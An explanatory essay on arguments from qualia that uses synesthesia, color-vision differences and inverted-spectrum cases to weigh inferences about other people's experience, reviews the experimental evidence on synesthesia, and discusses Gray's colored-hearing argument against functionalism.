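# Differences in Conscious Experience Between People, from Synesthesia to Color Vision, and What They Mean for Arguments from Qualia

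## Qualia, and the inference from one person's experience to another's

Anna and Ben look at the same letter A, printed in black. Both say that it is black, but Anna adds that she also sees red, as she does with every A. Ben doesn't understand what she means. Anna has synesthesia, a condition in which a stimulus or thought automatically triggers an additional experience, in her case a color for a letter. People also report many other differences in experience. Some say they have no mental images at all, and people with ordinary eyesight disagree about which shade of green is pure. Psychologists study these differences as facts about perception, and philosophers have also used them as evidence about what conscious experience is and how much anyone can know about another person's experience.

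Anna and Ben can both read the letter, name the color of the ink and copy the shape, but what it is like to look at the letter differs between them. Philosophers use "phenomenal character" for what an experience is like for the person having it, and "qualia" (singular "quale") for the felt qualities that make up that character, such as how red looks or how a burn hurts.

### Two senses of "qualia"

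That definition gives the thin sense of the word. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, gives the example of looking at a bright turquoise patch in a paint store. The experience is very different from looking at a dull brown patch, and anyone who attends to that difference is attending to qualia. Ned Block (1995), in *Qualia*, asks who could deny that qualia exist if this is all the word means. The thin sense leaves almost everything else open, including whether qualia are physical states of the brain and whether people can be mistaken about their own.

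The thick sense has much more in it. Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, an attack on the whole idea, listed four properties that he thought the philosophical tradition had given to qualia:

- They are ineffable. However eloquent the speaker, no description gets across exactly how something looks or tastes.
- They are intrinsic, meaning that an experience has them on its own account and owes them to nothing outside it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares mass, which an object has just by being the way it is, with weight, which depends on gravity.
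- They are private, in the strong sense that no comparison between two people's qualia is possible, whether by words, behavior or physiology.
- The person who has them apprehends them directly.

Other uses of "qualia" fall in between. According to Tye, the most common one today treats qualia as intrinsic features of an experience that are open to introspection, are not a matter of representing anything, and alone determine what the experience is like. So a philosopher who says there are no qualia may be rejecting one of these richer notions while agreeing that turquoise and brown look different.

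In the thin sense of "qualia", Anna's report of red is evidence that her qualia differ from Ben's, and one can ask how good that evidence is. In the thick sense, nobody could learn whether their qualia differ or match, because qualia are private by definition and so can't be compared. The thick sense also makes qualia easier to argue away, but a proof that nothing ineffable and incomparable exists would still leave Anna's red unexplained. Block complained that definitions like Dennett's result from letting people who reject qualia decide what the word means. He thought that people who believe in qualia should allow that we can misjudge our own and that science can investigate them.

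Some philosophers doubt that the thin sense is stable. Keith Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, calls the thick notion "classic" and the thin one "diet", and argues that the diet notion has no content of its own, because nothing phenomenal remains once the intrinsic, ineffable and subjective parts are removed. We would then only need to explain why experiences seem to have classic qualia. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, accepts that a synonym such as "what it's like" will not help, since the same worry applies to every similar phrase. He also refuses to define the notion by its causal role or by breaking it into parts, because that would beg the question against some theory. He relies on examples instead. The letter A can serve as one, and comparing Anna's experience of it with Ben's requires only the thin sense.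 Even Frankish would still have to explain why things seem one way to Anna and another way to Ben.

### Functionalism and representationalism

Two theories of mind recur in arguments about such cases, and each limits how much two people's experiences can differ.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. Pain is the usual example. A functionalist might define it, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does, as the state that results from cuts, scrapes and burns, produces a belief that something is wrong and a desire for relief, and makes people groan and pull away. A creature with a quite different chemistry could be in pain too, because the state's physical makeup does not matter. If functionalism is true of experience, two people who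 match in every such cause and effect must also match in what their experiences are like. Anna and Ben do not match in this way, because the letter makes her say "red" but does not make him say it. A functionalist can therefore accept her report. Two people with different experiences but exactly the same causes and effects would be a counterexample to functionalism, which is why its opponents have been so interested in inverted spectra.

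Representationalism is the view that what an experience represents determines its phenomenal character. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), Ludwig sees a real tomato in good light, while George Edward hallucinates a similar one. Both experiences represent a red, tomato-shaped thing, and on this view they are alike in color because both represent redness. Similarly, representationalists say that when a red flash leaves someone with a green afterimage, the visual experience falsely represents a green blob somewhere in the room. They also extend the account to bodily sensations, saying that an itch or a pain might represent damage to the body.

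No one thinks that representing red is enough by itself for an experience of red, because the word "rouge" on a blackboard represents red and the blackboard experiences nothing. Strong representationalists say that the right kind of representation is enough, for instance the kind that a working visual system produces. Weak representationalists say only that experiences always represent something, which allows their character to depend on something else as well. Only the strong view implies that if Anna's and Ben's experiences differ in character, they must differ in what they represent or how they represent it.

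### The everyday inference

Before Anna mentioned the red, Ben would have taken for granted that she saw the letter as he did. If he had spelled out his reasons, they might have gone like this:

1. When Ben looks at a black letter, he has an experience with a certain character.
2. That experience depends on his eyes and brain, and it leads him to call the letter black and to group it with other black things.
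3. Anna has eyes and a brain of the same kind, and she uses the same words and sorts things the same way.
4. Like causes have like effects.
5. So Anna's experience is probably like his.

John Stuart Mill published the classic version of this reasoning, the argument from analogy, in 1865. He argued that other people have feelings because they have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in his own case. Step 5 is the stronger claim that the feelings are also alike. Anna's red casts doubt only on this added likeness, since nobody who hears her describe it would conclude that she has no experiences.

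Philosophers have raised several objections to Mill's argument, which Anita Avramides reviews in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*. One is that it generalizes from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* illustrates this with two hundred similar cars on a freeway, where a driver who sees a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one car has very little reason to think the others have one too. Bryan Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, answers that the objection misunderstands how analogies work and that they can be well suited to drawing conclusions from one instance, though he grants that the argument has other difficulties. A. J. Ayer answered instead that each person has observed the link between his own mental states and his behavior many times and in many settings. Ayer's answer may help Mill, but it gives much less support to step 5, because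 Ben is still one person however many letters he looks at, and he cannot find out from his own history how much people vary.

Another objection is that no one can check the conclusion, even by reading minds. If Ben came to have Anna's experience, it would then be his experience, and so, as Ayer put it, "telepathy is no better than the telephone". Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied that if no one can verify the conclusion, no one can refute it either. This reply is fair if the conclusion is that other people have minds. But it concedes too much if the conclusion is that their experiences are like ours, since people do produce evidence against that, as Anna has just done.

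Hyslop also insisted that step 4 must argue from like causes to like effects. Arguing from like effects back to like causes is invalid, because quite different inner states might produce the same behavior. His version therefore depends more on the likeness between Anna's body and Ben's than on her saying "black" when he does.

Many philosophers now prefer to argue that other people's mental states are the best explanation of their behavior, much as electrons are the best explanation of what physicists observe. Robert Pargetter, who defended this approach in 1984, considered it implausible that others have mental states of an entirely different nature from one's own. He may well be right, but a smaller difference, such as an extra color or a shifted green, is compatible with nearly everything people do, and sometimes it best explains what they say. If Anna insists year after year that the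 letter A is red, the simplest explanation may be that she sees red when she looks at it. Inference to the best explanation can therefore support the conclusion that people's experiences differ as easily as the conclusion that they are alike.

The everyday inference can fail for taste. Cilantro tastes of soap to a small percentage of people, and researchers have traced the difference to variation in the genes for smell receptors. Someone who assumed that everybody tastes cilantro as he does would be wrong about those people, because their smell receptors differ from his, which makes step 3 false of them in the relevant respect. The case doesn't count against step 4, since the difference in taste came with a difference in receptors.

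### Three ways for experience to vary

Inter-subjective variation is a difference in phenomenal character between people facing the same stimulus. How much it weakens the inference from one person's experience to another's depends on whether and how it could be detected.

Some differences, such as the soapy cilantro and the red A, show in ordinary behavior or in what people say. Ben can discover them by asking, or by noticing who picks the cilantro out of a salad. They may still go unnoticed for years, because people rarely think to ask what color a letter is.

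Other differences show only under a special test. Two people with normal color vision can agree all their lives that grass is green, then disagree when an experimenter asks them to pick the light that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Alex Byrne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, considers such disagreements actual cases of "shifted" qualia and attributes them, among other things, to differences in the lens of the eye and in the pigments of its light-sensitive cells. He notes that this reading assumes we can meaningfully compare experiences across people. Philosophers associate Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick with the view that we can't. If that view is right, the test shows that people choose different lights, but not whether their experiences match.

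Finally, some supposed differences could never show in behavior. Two people who differed in this way would name, sort and compare everything alike on any behavioral test anyone could devise. In practice, such differences are hard to distinguish from ones that have not shown yet. Byrne calls a difference "behaviorally detectable" if a test could reveal it in principle. He points out in *Notes to Inverted Qualia* that the signs might be extremely subtle, so a detectable inversion could exist without anyone knowing.

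Differences in experience can also be undetectable in a weaker or a stronger sense. A difference in behavior implies a difference in functional organization, which implies a physical difference, but the reverse implications don't hold. Two people could behave alike in every circumstance and still have differently organized brains. A physical examination would miss a difference in their experiences only if their bodies were exact duplicates, and a physicalist (someone who holds that everything real is physical) denies that duplicates could have different experiences.

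### Locke's violet and marigold

The inverted spectrum is the standard example of a difference in experience that could never be detected, and its earliest explicit statement is in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke imagined that a violet produced in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Both men would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they could tell the flowers apart, use the words correctly and understand each other. Locke's point was that neither man would have a false idea of either flower. He also thought that nobody could ever discover the difference, because neither man can get inside the other's body to see what appearances its organs produce. Byrne observes that in Locke's case the inversion is present from birth, and the two men speak the same language and behave alike. The modern version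 usually swaps red and green.

Locke attributed his inversion to "the different Structure of our Organs". His two men therefore differ physically, and Ben's step 3 would be false of them, as it is of people with unusual smell receptors. Locke describes a difference that behavior cannot reveal, but he does not discuss whether an anatomist could find it.

Normal human beings probably could not be inverted in quite this way without anyone being able to tell, because human color experience is asymmetrical. Yellows are most vivid when they are light, and blues when they are darker. A man with blue and yellow exchanged, but otherwise normal, would judge the most vivid of the shades he calls blue to be lighter than the most vivid of those he calls yellow, and everyone else would say the opposite. An experimenter could therefore detect his inversion with a special test. Philosophers who want a strictly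 undetectable case have turned to imaginary perceivers with black-and-white vision or with a color sense that has the needed symmetry.

Locke believed that people's ideas of color are mostly very nearly alike. He said that many reasons could be offered for this but chose not to give them. Some fifteen years earlier, Nicolas Malebranche had, by contrast, doubted that many people have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue. According to *Notes to Other Minds* (Avramides 2023), Malebranche also held that guesses about another man's thoughts are more certain than guesses about his sensations.

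Byrne turns Locke's worry into an argument that applies to Ben's inference. One claim is that ripe tomatoes look to other people the way they look to Ben. A rival claim is that they look to other people the way cucumbers look to Ben. What others do and say does not favor the first claim over the second, and Ben has no other evidence that does. If his evidence does not favor a claim over its rival, he does not know that the claim is true. So he does not know how tomatoes look to anyone else. Block accepted a conclusion of this kind in 1990: "we simply do not know whether spectrum inversion obtains or not."

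A representationalist can reject the first step. If having the experience in question is just having something look red, then people who say that tomatoes look red to them have supplied the evidence. Others reject the second step because human eyes and brains are much alike. This biological reply seems better for anyone who has not already accepted representationalism, but its strength depends on how alike people are, and small bodily differences, such as those in the genes for smell receptors, can matter a great deal to experience.

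Real cases can help here in a way that imaginary ones cannot. If Anna does see red where Ben sees only black, then two people with similar bodies, similar behavior and a common language can differ in experience. The inference from one person's experience to another's might then be unreliable everywhere, or it might fail only for some people and some experiences, as it does for the taste of cilantro. Many philosophical arguments are worded as though "what it is like to see red" were one thing shared by everyone with normal sight. If people with normal sight differ in this, it is unclear which of those arguments still work.

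## What synesthetes report and how the reports have been tested

Anna's colored letters are an example of grapheme-color synesthesia (a grapheme is a letter or a digit), one of the most common and best-studied forms of synesthesia. Psychologists call the letter A the inducer and the red it triggers the concurrent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the link usually runs one way, so a red car would not make her think of an A. The colors vary between synesthetes, although A is red for many of them, and they can be as exact as eggshell white.

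Ben has only Anna's word for all this. For a long time psychologists also had little besides synesthetes' own reports, and some suspected that synesthetes were inventing their colors, speaking in metaphors or remembering the painted letters of a childhood toy. Most of the tests below began as attempts to rule out one of these explanations.

### Forms of synesthesia

Some synesthetes see colors when they hear music. Others see the months laid out in space, perhaps as an ellipse around the body. For a few, words have tastes. In *Defining synaesthesia*, Julia Simner (2012) describes a man known as MM, for whom the name John tastes of cornbread. Another, PS, has an overwhelming thought of orange-flavored jelly when he encounters the word "shoulder", but tastes nothing. Others experience the letter a as a busy mother and the number 9 as a devoted husband. Simner counted 61 reported types in 2012,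 and the count is now above 75, though researchers have not confirmed all of them objectively.

The popular description of synesthesia as a "merging of the senses" fits only some of these cases. In one survey that Simner cites, units of language such as letters and words triggered 88% of the synesthesias, and a concurrent like PS's jelly is closer to a thought than to a sensation. Anyone using synesthesia as evidence about qualia therefore has to choose cases carefully. MM's cornbread is plausibly an extra felt quality, while the motherliness of the letter a might be only a persistent idea.

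Grapheme-color synesthetes differ in how they experience the color. Projectors see it out in space, often on the letter itself, like a colored transparency laid over it. Associators see it "in the mind's eye". Of the 40 synesthetes in *Investigation of the relationship between neuroplasticity and grapheme-color synesthesia*, 26 were projectors and 14 were associators. Some associators don't see the color anywhere and say they just know that A is red. Ben could reply that he knows bananas are yellow too, but sees no yellow when he reads the word. If Anna were one of these "know-associators", her report would be much weaker evidence that her experience of the letter differs from his. A projector's report is harder to explain away in this way.

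Synesthetes also differ in what triggers the color. In "lower" synesthesia, the trigger is the shape on the page, so an italic *a* might differ in color from an upright one. In "higher" synesthesia, it is what the person takes the shape to be. Simner thinks most people with colored letters have the higher kind, but she based this on her own observation and the published cases, since nobody had tested it systematically.

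In higher synesthesia, a mark that could be either a B or a 13 may have one color between A and C and another between 12 and 14. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Synesthesia* describes people for whom 5, the Roman numeral V and a group of five dots are all the same green. If small 3s form a large 5, the color can change as the person's attention moves from the small digits to the large one. Something similar happens with speech. In the McGurk illusion, watching a speaker's lips changes which sound people hear. *Colored-speech synaesthesia is triggered by multisensory, not unisensory, perception* (2009) found that the colors nine synesthetes experienced depended on the word they seemed to hear. Appearance can still matter a little. One synesthete, AED, sees more saturated colors for letters in Times than for the same letters in a font called Sand.

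Higher synesthesia makes the everyday inference from one person's experience to another's riskier than the cilantro case did, because the difference need not be in the sense organs. If Anna sees red only once she has recognized the letter, her eyes could be exactly like Ben's. The difference would then be later in processing, where it is much harder to check that two people are of the same kind.

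### Consistency over time

The standard test of synesthesia is a surprise retest. In *Coloured speech perception*, Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1993) studied nine people who reported seeing colors when they heard words. The researchers asked them what color each of 130 words, phrases and letters had. More than a year later, they asked again without warning, and 92.3% of the answers were identical. Nine other people, matched for age, gender, IQ and memory, had to make up a color for each item. They knew a retest was coming and took it after only a week, on a sample of the list, but repeated just 37.6% of their answers.

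That result is very hard to reconcile with the suspicion that synesthetes make up their colors as they go along, but it does not show that they see the colors. Many people could recite an old telephone number if asked without warning a year later, and someone who had learned from a set of magnets that A is red, and never forgot it, would also pass the test. Some synesthetes do seem to have acquired their colors from childhood toys. This does not count against the experience, because the magnets might explain why Anna's A is red rather than blue without explaining why she sees a color at all.

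Most researchers now use the Synesthesia Battery, a quicker online version that David Eagleman and colleagues introduced in 2007. It presents each letter or digit three times in random order, and the participant picks a color each time from a palette of more than 16 million. The program scores how far apart the three choices are, from 0 for identical colors to about 4, and anyone below 1 counts as a synesthete. The 40 synesthetes mentioned above averaged 0.62, and 38 controls averaged 2.55.

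Small details of such a test can bias its results. Romke Rouw and Nicholas Root reported in 2019, using data from the Battery, that synesthetes were especially likely to choose pure hues. Root later noticed, in *SynesthesiaColorPicker* (2026), that the ends of the Battery's color slider were always set to pure hues, so anyone who dragged the pointer to the edge got one. With a color wheel, which has no ends, synesthetes and non-synesthetes chose these hues about equally often.

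A more serious problem is circularity. Researchers have usually admitted people to their studies only if they pass a consistency test, and then reported that synesthetes are consistent. Simner made this objection in 2012, after working on a large survey in which only one in six of those who first reported synesthesia were classified as synesthetes. Most of the others later said they were not synesthetes. Some had misunderstood the question, such as artists who thought it was about a heightened appreciation of color, and others admitted making up their reports. But a minority understood the description and maintained that they had synesthesia, yet failed the consistency test. A few had said from the start that their colors were not stable.

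There is now some evidence that such people exist. Root, Chkhaidze and colleagues (2025) found in *How "diagnostic" criteria interact to shape synesthetic behavior* that self-reported synesthetes who fail the consistency test can still behave like synesthetes on other tests. Dropping the consistency requirement did not significantly change the size of the effects they measured. They conclude that a person's own report is sometimes enough for a diagnosis.

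Consistency can also occur where people report no color. Most synesthetes have a few letters without a color, and tests normally let them skip these. Root made them choose one anyway. The 113 self-reported synesthetes in his sample said that about 12% of letters had no color. They chose less consistently for those letters than for their colored ones, but their average consistency was still close to the usual cutoff for synesthesia and clearly better than that of non-synesthetes. So consistency and color experience each seem to occur without the other. A retest is still a good way to catch people who invent their answers, but a poor measure of whether someone is having an experience.

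### How common synesthesia is

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites estimates of synesthesia's prevalence ranging from 1 in 25,000 people to 1 in 20. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers found synesthetes, which forms of synesthesia they counted, and how strictly they tested for it.

*Synaesthesia: prevalence and familiality* (Baron-Cohen, Burt and colleagues, 1996) estimated that about 1 in 2,000 people in the city of Cambridge had synesthesia. It relied on people responding to advertisements, which many synesthetes would not do because they don't know their experience is unusual or don't think it worth reporting. *Synaesthesia: the prevalence of atypical cross-modal experiences* (Simner, Mulvenna and colleagues, 2006) was the first study to test a sample that was not self-selected. It screened 500 people in Scotland for nine forms of synesthesia and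 found that 4.4% had at least one. The figure would have been higher if the study had counted people who see months or numbers laid out in space.

The figure is lower for colored letters and digits alone. Carmichael, Down and colleagues (2015), in *Validating a standardised test battery for synesthesia*, had psychology students at Edinburgh each recruit eight people without telling them what the study was about. Of 2,847 participants, 140 (4.9%) said that letters or digits gave them a color experience, but only 34 of those 140 (1.2% of all participants) scored below the cutoff of 1 on the Battery. Scores are continuous, so the count depends on where the cutoff is set. A looser cutoff of 1.43, which other researchers had recommended, roughly doubled the number of synesthetes to 69 (2.4%).

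They called the people who scored 1 or more "malingerers", which assumes an answer to the question Simner had raised. The self-reported 4.9% is surely too high, given how many people in the earlier survey withdrew their claims. The 1.2% is best read as the share of people with stable colors, and it may leave out some people whose colors are unstable. Either way, synesthetes are too common for Ben to treat Anna as a freak exception. Even on the strict criterion, a lecture hall of 200 students would probably include two or three people with colored letters or digits.

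### Stroop interference and "4 + 3"

Other tests look for effects of the synesthetic color on a task that doesn't require it. In the ordinary Stroop task, people take longer to name the ink color of the word "green" when it is printed in red, because they can't help reading the word. The synesthetic version uses single letters. If A is red for Anna, she should be slower to name the ink color of a blue A than of a red one, while Ben should show no such difference. Synesthetes do show this pattern. They also counted the fingers in pictures of hands faster when the fingers were painted in the color they associate with that number.

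Mike Dixon and colleagues (2000) found the effect for a digit that never appeared. They showed a synesthete the sum "4 + 3", then a patch of color to name. The synesthete named the color more slowly when it differed from their own color for 7. Thinking of the number must therefore have been enough to bring up its color, or at least something that interfered with naming another color. The result is also one of the better demonstrations of higher synesthesia.

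Stroop interference is good evidence that the association is automatic, since a synesthete who was only speaking metaphorically about the color of 7 would have no reason to slow down. It is much more doubtful that the interference is evidence of a color experience. In the ordinary Stroop task, the word "green" in red ink interferes because of its meaning, even though it doesn't look green to anybody.

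Beat Meier and Nicolas Rothen (2009) made the same point by experiment. They trained non-synesthetes for several weeks to associate particular digits with particular colors, and afterwards they showed interference much as synesthetes do. The training may have given them synesthesia, but a strong association without color experience would explain the result just as well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most studies suggest that people cannot acquire synesthesia by training, while some more recent ones with much heavier training suggest that they can. If heavy training does make people see colors, then training may tend to produce both interference and color experience, but at different stages. Until that is settled, researchers can't use a Stroop effect to determine whether a person experiences colors or only associates them with digits.

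The 2025 results of Root and colleagues somewhat support the synesthetes' reports. The size of the Stroop effect depended on how consistent people's colors were, but only among those who reported synesthesia. So consistency alone does not explain the interference, and the report seems to add information that the retest does not capture.

### Digits on matching backgrounds, and shapes that pop out

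If a digit really looks colored to a synesthete, its color should affect how easy it is to see. Daniel Smilek and colleagues (2001) tested this by showing a synesthete they called C digits on backgrounds that either matched her color for the digit or did not. C had difficulty making out a black 2 on a background of her color for 2. She also had trouble finding a 2 or a 4 among other digits when the background matched her color for it. She had no such difficulty when the background did not match.

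Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues (2009) got a similar result from people who were not synesthetes by hypnotizing highly suggestible volunteers and suggesting to them that certain digits had certain colors. Afterwards the volunteers reported seeing the colors and behaved much as C had. Some researchers conclude that hypnosis can produce real synesthetic experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the volunteers may simply have been behaving as if they saw the colors. In that case, C's results do not prove that she saw colors either.

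A general weakness of this kind of test is that the synesthete shows her color by doing badly, which is easy, whether on purpose or because she expects to. It would be more convincing if synesthetes could do something that other people can't.

Vilayanur Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard (2001) hid a triangle made of 2s in a field of 5s, all printed in black. The two digits look much alike, so most people have to search for the triangle. But it should "pop out" at once for a synesthete who sees 2s in one color and 5s in another, and for some synesthetes it apparently did. Pretending to see the colors would not help someone find the triangle faster.

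This is also the result that has held up least well. Rothen and Meier (2009), in *Do Synesthetes Have a General Advantage in Visual Search and Episodic Memory?*, briefly showed 26 synesthetes and controls a square, triangle, rectangle or hexagon made of graphemes and hidden among other graphemes. The synesthetes were no better than the controls at identifying the shape in either of two sessions. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest advantage, and some synesthetes, perhaps strong projectors, may have one. Most may not because, in higher synesthesia, a 2 gets its color only after the person has recognized it as a 2, so the color cannot make it stand out beforehand.

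### Pupils that respond to synesthetic brightness

A recent study tested for synesthetic color by measuring pupil size, which people do not normally control. Pupils narrow in bright light and widen in dim light. They also respond, more weakly, to brightness that is not in the light reaching the eye, such as the brightness of an imagined scene. So if 5 is pale yellow to a synesthete and 8 is dark brown, her pupils should be a little smaller when she looks at the 5, even if both digits are gray.

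Strauch, Leenaars and Rouw (2026), in *Pupil size reveals the perceptual quality and effortless nature of synesthesia*, tested this on 16 grapheme-color synesthetes and two control groups of 16. Each participant looked at a gray digit on a dark gray screen for four seconds while a camera recorded their pupil size. The researchers made digits that cover more of the screen, such as 8, slightly dimmer than digits like 1 to even out the light. After each digit, the synesthetes used sliders to set the hue, saturation and lightness of the color they had experienced. The "active" controls also had to pick a color for each digit, although they saw none, while the "passive" controls only looked at the digits. Everyone completed 120 valid trials, 12 for each digit.

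As predicted, the synesthetes' pupils were smaller for digits with lighter reported colors and larger for digits with darker ones (p < 0.001). The effect was stronger for digits they had rated as strongly linked to a color (p = 0.002). In the active controls, the lightness of the chosen color had no significant effect. Average lightness was almost identical in the two groups, so this was not because the controls had chosen less varied or generally darker colors. In a second block, the synesthetes looked at discs in their own colors, and their pupils changed in the same direction, but more strongly and sooner. All the changes were small, and even for the discs the difference in pupil size was at most about 0.3 mm.

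The weak point is the comparison between the groups. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both, because the second result may have just missed the threshold. The proper check is to test in one statistical model whether the effect of lightness differs between the groups. Strauch and colleagues did this and found no significant difference (p = 0.342). When a reviewer challenged them on this, they replied that the groups might differ in degree, and that they could not clearly determine from their data whether the groups also differ in kind.

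Strauch and colleagues did report a significant result (F = 3.86, p = 0.021) from a more complicated model that also accounted for how strongly each digit was linked to its color. They read it as a sign that the groups differ after all, but this reading is probably mistaken. The separate results were t = 2.59 for synesthetes and t = 1.01 for controls, and the average of their squares is 3.86. That is the value one would expect from a test of whether there is an effect in either group, and the synesthetes' result could make such a test significant by itself. Strauch and colleagues caution that their breakdown by group does not directly test whether the two effects differ. They also never showed the colored discs to the controls, so the synesthetes' pupils might just react somewhat more to brightness in general.

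The evidence from within the synesthete group is better. A synesthete's pupils changed from one gray digit to another in line with the colors she reported, and most strongly for the digits she had rated as most strongly colored. It is hard to see how she could have produced this pattern deliberately. Consistency did not predict the pupil response, but the synesthetes were all so consistent that there was little variation to test.

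Since pupils also respond to imagined brightness, Strauch and colleagues had to show that the synesthetes were not deliberately picturing their colors. They gave two reasons for thinking so:

- **Speed.** The pupils began to respond to real discs after about 330 ms and to synesthetic colors after about 870 ms. If pupils take as long to react to an inner color as to an outer one, the color must have been there by 540 ms. Recognizing a digit takes at least 150 of those, leaving 390 ms, and earlier work suggests that forming a mental image takes 500 ms or more.
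- **Effort.** Pupils widen when people work hard at something. They widened faster in the active controls than in the synesthetes, who had the same task, and the synesthetes did not differ significantly from the passive controls, who had no task.

The figure of 870 ms is less exact than it looks because it comes from testing one time point after another without correcting for the number of tests. A larger problem is that the argument rules out only slow, effortful imagining of a color. Someone who has paired 5 with yellow since childhood might picture yellow quickly and without trying. Strauch and colleagues suggest testing whether the pupils of people trained to associate digits with colors would ever respond as fast as a synesthete's. That experiment is worth doing because it is the most likely to distinguish a synesthetic color from a well-practiced thought of a color.

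### What the color is like

Despite these doubts, it would be odd to dismiss Anna's report as imagination. People like her give the same answers years apart, colors that aren't on the page slow them down, and their pupils change with the brightness of colors that only they report. Something automatic is happening, and some kind of sensory experience is probably the best explanation, at least for synesthetes who say they see their colors rather than merely know them. Brain imaging has been less helpful, because researchers disagree about what the scans show.

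Ben cannot learn from any of this what Anna's red is like. The pupil responds to brightness, so a pale yellow and an equally pale blue could produce the same response. Strauch and colleagues hope that pupil size will provide a common unit for comparing the experiences of two people who both report a bright blue. But even if their pupils narrowed by the same fraction of a millimeter, we could not conclude that the two blues look alike, just as we could not for two people looking at a real blue disc.

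With a color picker, Anna can move the sliders until the patch on the screen matches her A, and Ben can then look at the patch. But she has matched her experience of the letter to her own experience of the patch. Even if the match is perfect, and her synesthetic red is just like the red she gets from tomatoes, Ben learns what her A is like only if the patch looks the same to both of them. Locke raised the possibility that it might not when he supposed that a violet could look to one person the way a marigold looks to another.

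## Colored hearing as a counterexample to functionalism

People with colored hearing see colors when they hear words. They can compare the red they see on hearing a word with the red they see when they look at a tomato, although other people can't check whether that synesthetic red is like their own. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray based an argument against functionalism on such comparisons. In a series of papers from 1997 onward, he and his colleagues argued that people with colored hearing have the same color experience in two quite different functional roles. If so, an experience's functional role can't be what makes it feel the way it does.

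Most opponents of functionalism have used imaginary cases, such as the inverted spectrum, which require comparing the experiences of two people. Gray uses real synesthetes and compares two experiences within the same person.

### Gray's two arguments

Suppose that a woman with colored hearing sees green whenever she hears the word "train", and that it is exactly the green she sees when she looks at a certain leaf. The argument that Gray and his colleagues published in 2002 can then be put like this:

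1. If functionalism is true of experience, any difference in function brings a difference in qualia.
2. The green she gets from the leaf differs in function from the green she gets from the word. Light reaching her eyes causes one, and speech reaching her ears causes the other.
3. The two greens are the same quale.
4. So there is a difference in function without a difference in qualia.
5. So functionalism is not true of experience.

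Gray thought one well-supported case would be enough, because functionalists offer their theory as a general account of consciousness.

Inverted spectra threaten a different claim from Premise 1. Gray, Parslow and colleagues (2006) explain in *Evidence Against Functionalism from Neuroimaging of the Alien Colour Effect in Synaesthesia* that anyone who identifies a kind of experience with its functional role must accept two claims. The first is that experiences that feel different must have different roles, and the second is that experiences with different roles must feel different. An inverted spectrum would be a counterexample to the first claim, while Gray meant colored hearing as a counterexample to the second.

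Some people with colored hearing also have what Gray called the alien color effect, in which the name of a color makes them see a different color. Hearing "red", for example, might make them see green. His group found that these synesthetes named colors more slowly in a Stroop task, presumably because the correct name made them see another color. In 2006 the group reported brain scans of people doing the task. Activity in the hippocampus distinguished synesthetes with the effect from synesthetes without it and from non-synesthetes. Gray's group took this as confirmation that the alien colors are real, because an existing proposal was that the hippocampus handles conflicts between conscious experiences. But the hippocampus is best known for its role in memory, and a conflict with a strongly remembered color might engage it too.

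The effect mattered to Gray because it puts the two functions in conflict. Seeing a color normally helps people name it, but an alien color interferes with naming. He thought this was the opposite of what one would expect if color qualia had evolved to serve color vision.

Gray's second argument is that, conversely, one function can give rise to two kinds of qualia. When the woman hears "train", she experiences both a sound and a color. Yet Gray regarded hearing as a single function, with one set of relations between inputs and outputs.

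This argument is much weaker than the other one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a single sound may feed two subsystems with different functions, one in the auditory part of the brain and one in the visual part. The reply looks right, because the two experiences share a cause but have different effects. Hearing the word leads the woman to repeat it or look up at the departures board, while seeing the color leads her to say "green". A functional role includes effects, so the two experiences have different roles, as a functionalist would expect. The same thing often happens in ordinary perception. One bite of an apple produces both a crunch and a sweet taste, and nobody takes that as evidence against functionalism.

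### Weak and strong functionalism

The first argument is harder to dismiss. In *Synaesthesia, Functionalism and Phenomenology*, Macpherson (2007) begins her reply by separating two versions of functionalism. Weak functionalists hold that mental states of different types have different functional roles. Strong functionalists add the converse, that states with different roles are of different types. Only the strong version includes premise 1. A weak functionalist can accept that the same green has one role when it comes from a leaf and another when it comes from a word, as long as no other quale ever has either role.

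Macpherson sees no significant theoretical advantage in holding the strong version. That seems too quick, because some functionalists want to identify an experience of green with a state that has a certain role. Every experience of green must then have that role, and every state with that role must be an experience of green. Gray targeted these "reductive" functionalists in 2006. A weak functionalist can say that an experience's role determines how it feels, but still has to explain what the two experiences of green have in common if it isn't a role.

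Weak functionalism is enough for someone in Ben's position, though, because it lets him infer that another person's experience is like his if it has the same role. Premise 1 would also let him infer a difference in experience from any difference in role, which would make experiences differ far too easily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that green may make one person think of Islam, another of Ireland and a third of envy. If all such effects counted, no two people would ever have had the same experience of green, nor would one person at different times. In Macpherson's own example, an experience of black and white stripes might remind her of mint humbugs one day and of the St. Mirren football team the next.

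Strong functionalists therefore need to say which part of the role counts. Macpherson calls this part the core role and suggests that in Gray's case it could be whatever the two experiences share. For red, she proposes that an experience might have the core role if it results from activity in V4, a color-processing area of the visual cortex, and produces the belief that one is experiencing red. If the green from the word and the green from the leaf share a core role of this kind, they don't differ in function in the relevant sense, and premise 2 is false.

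If functionalists are allowed to choose the core after finding out which experiences feel alike, no case could count against them. It is also odd for a functionalist to include V4 in the core, since functionalism holds that a state's physical makeup does not matter.

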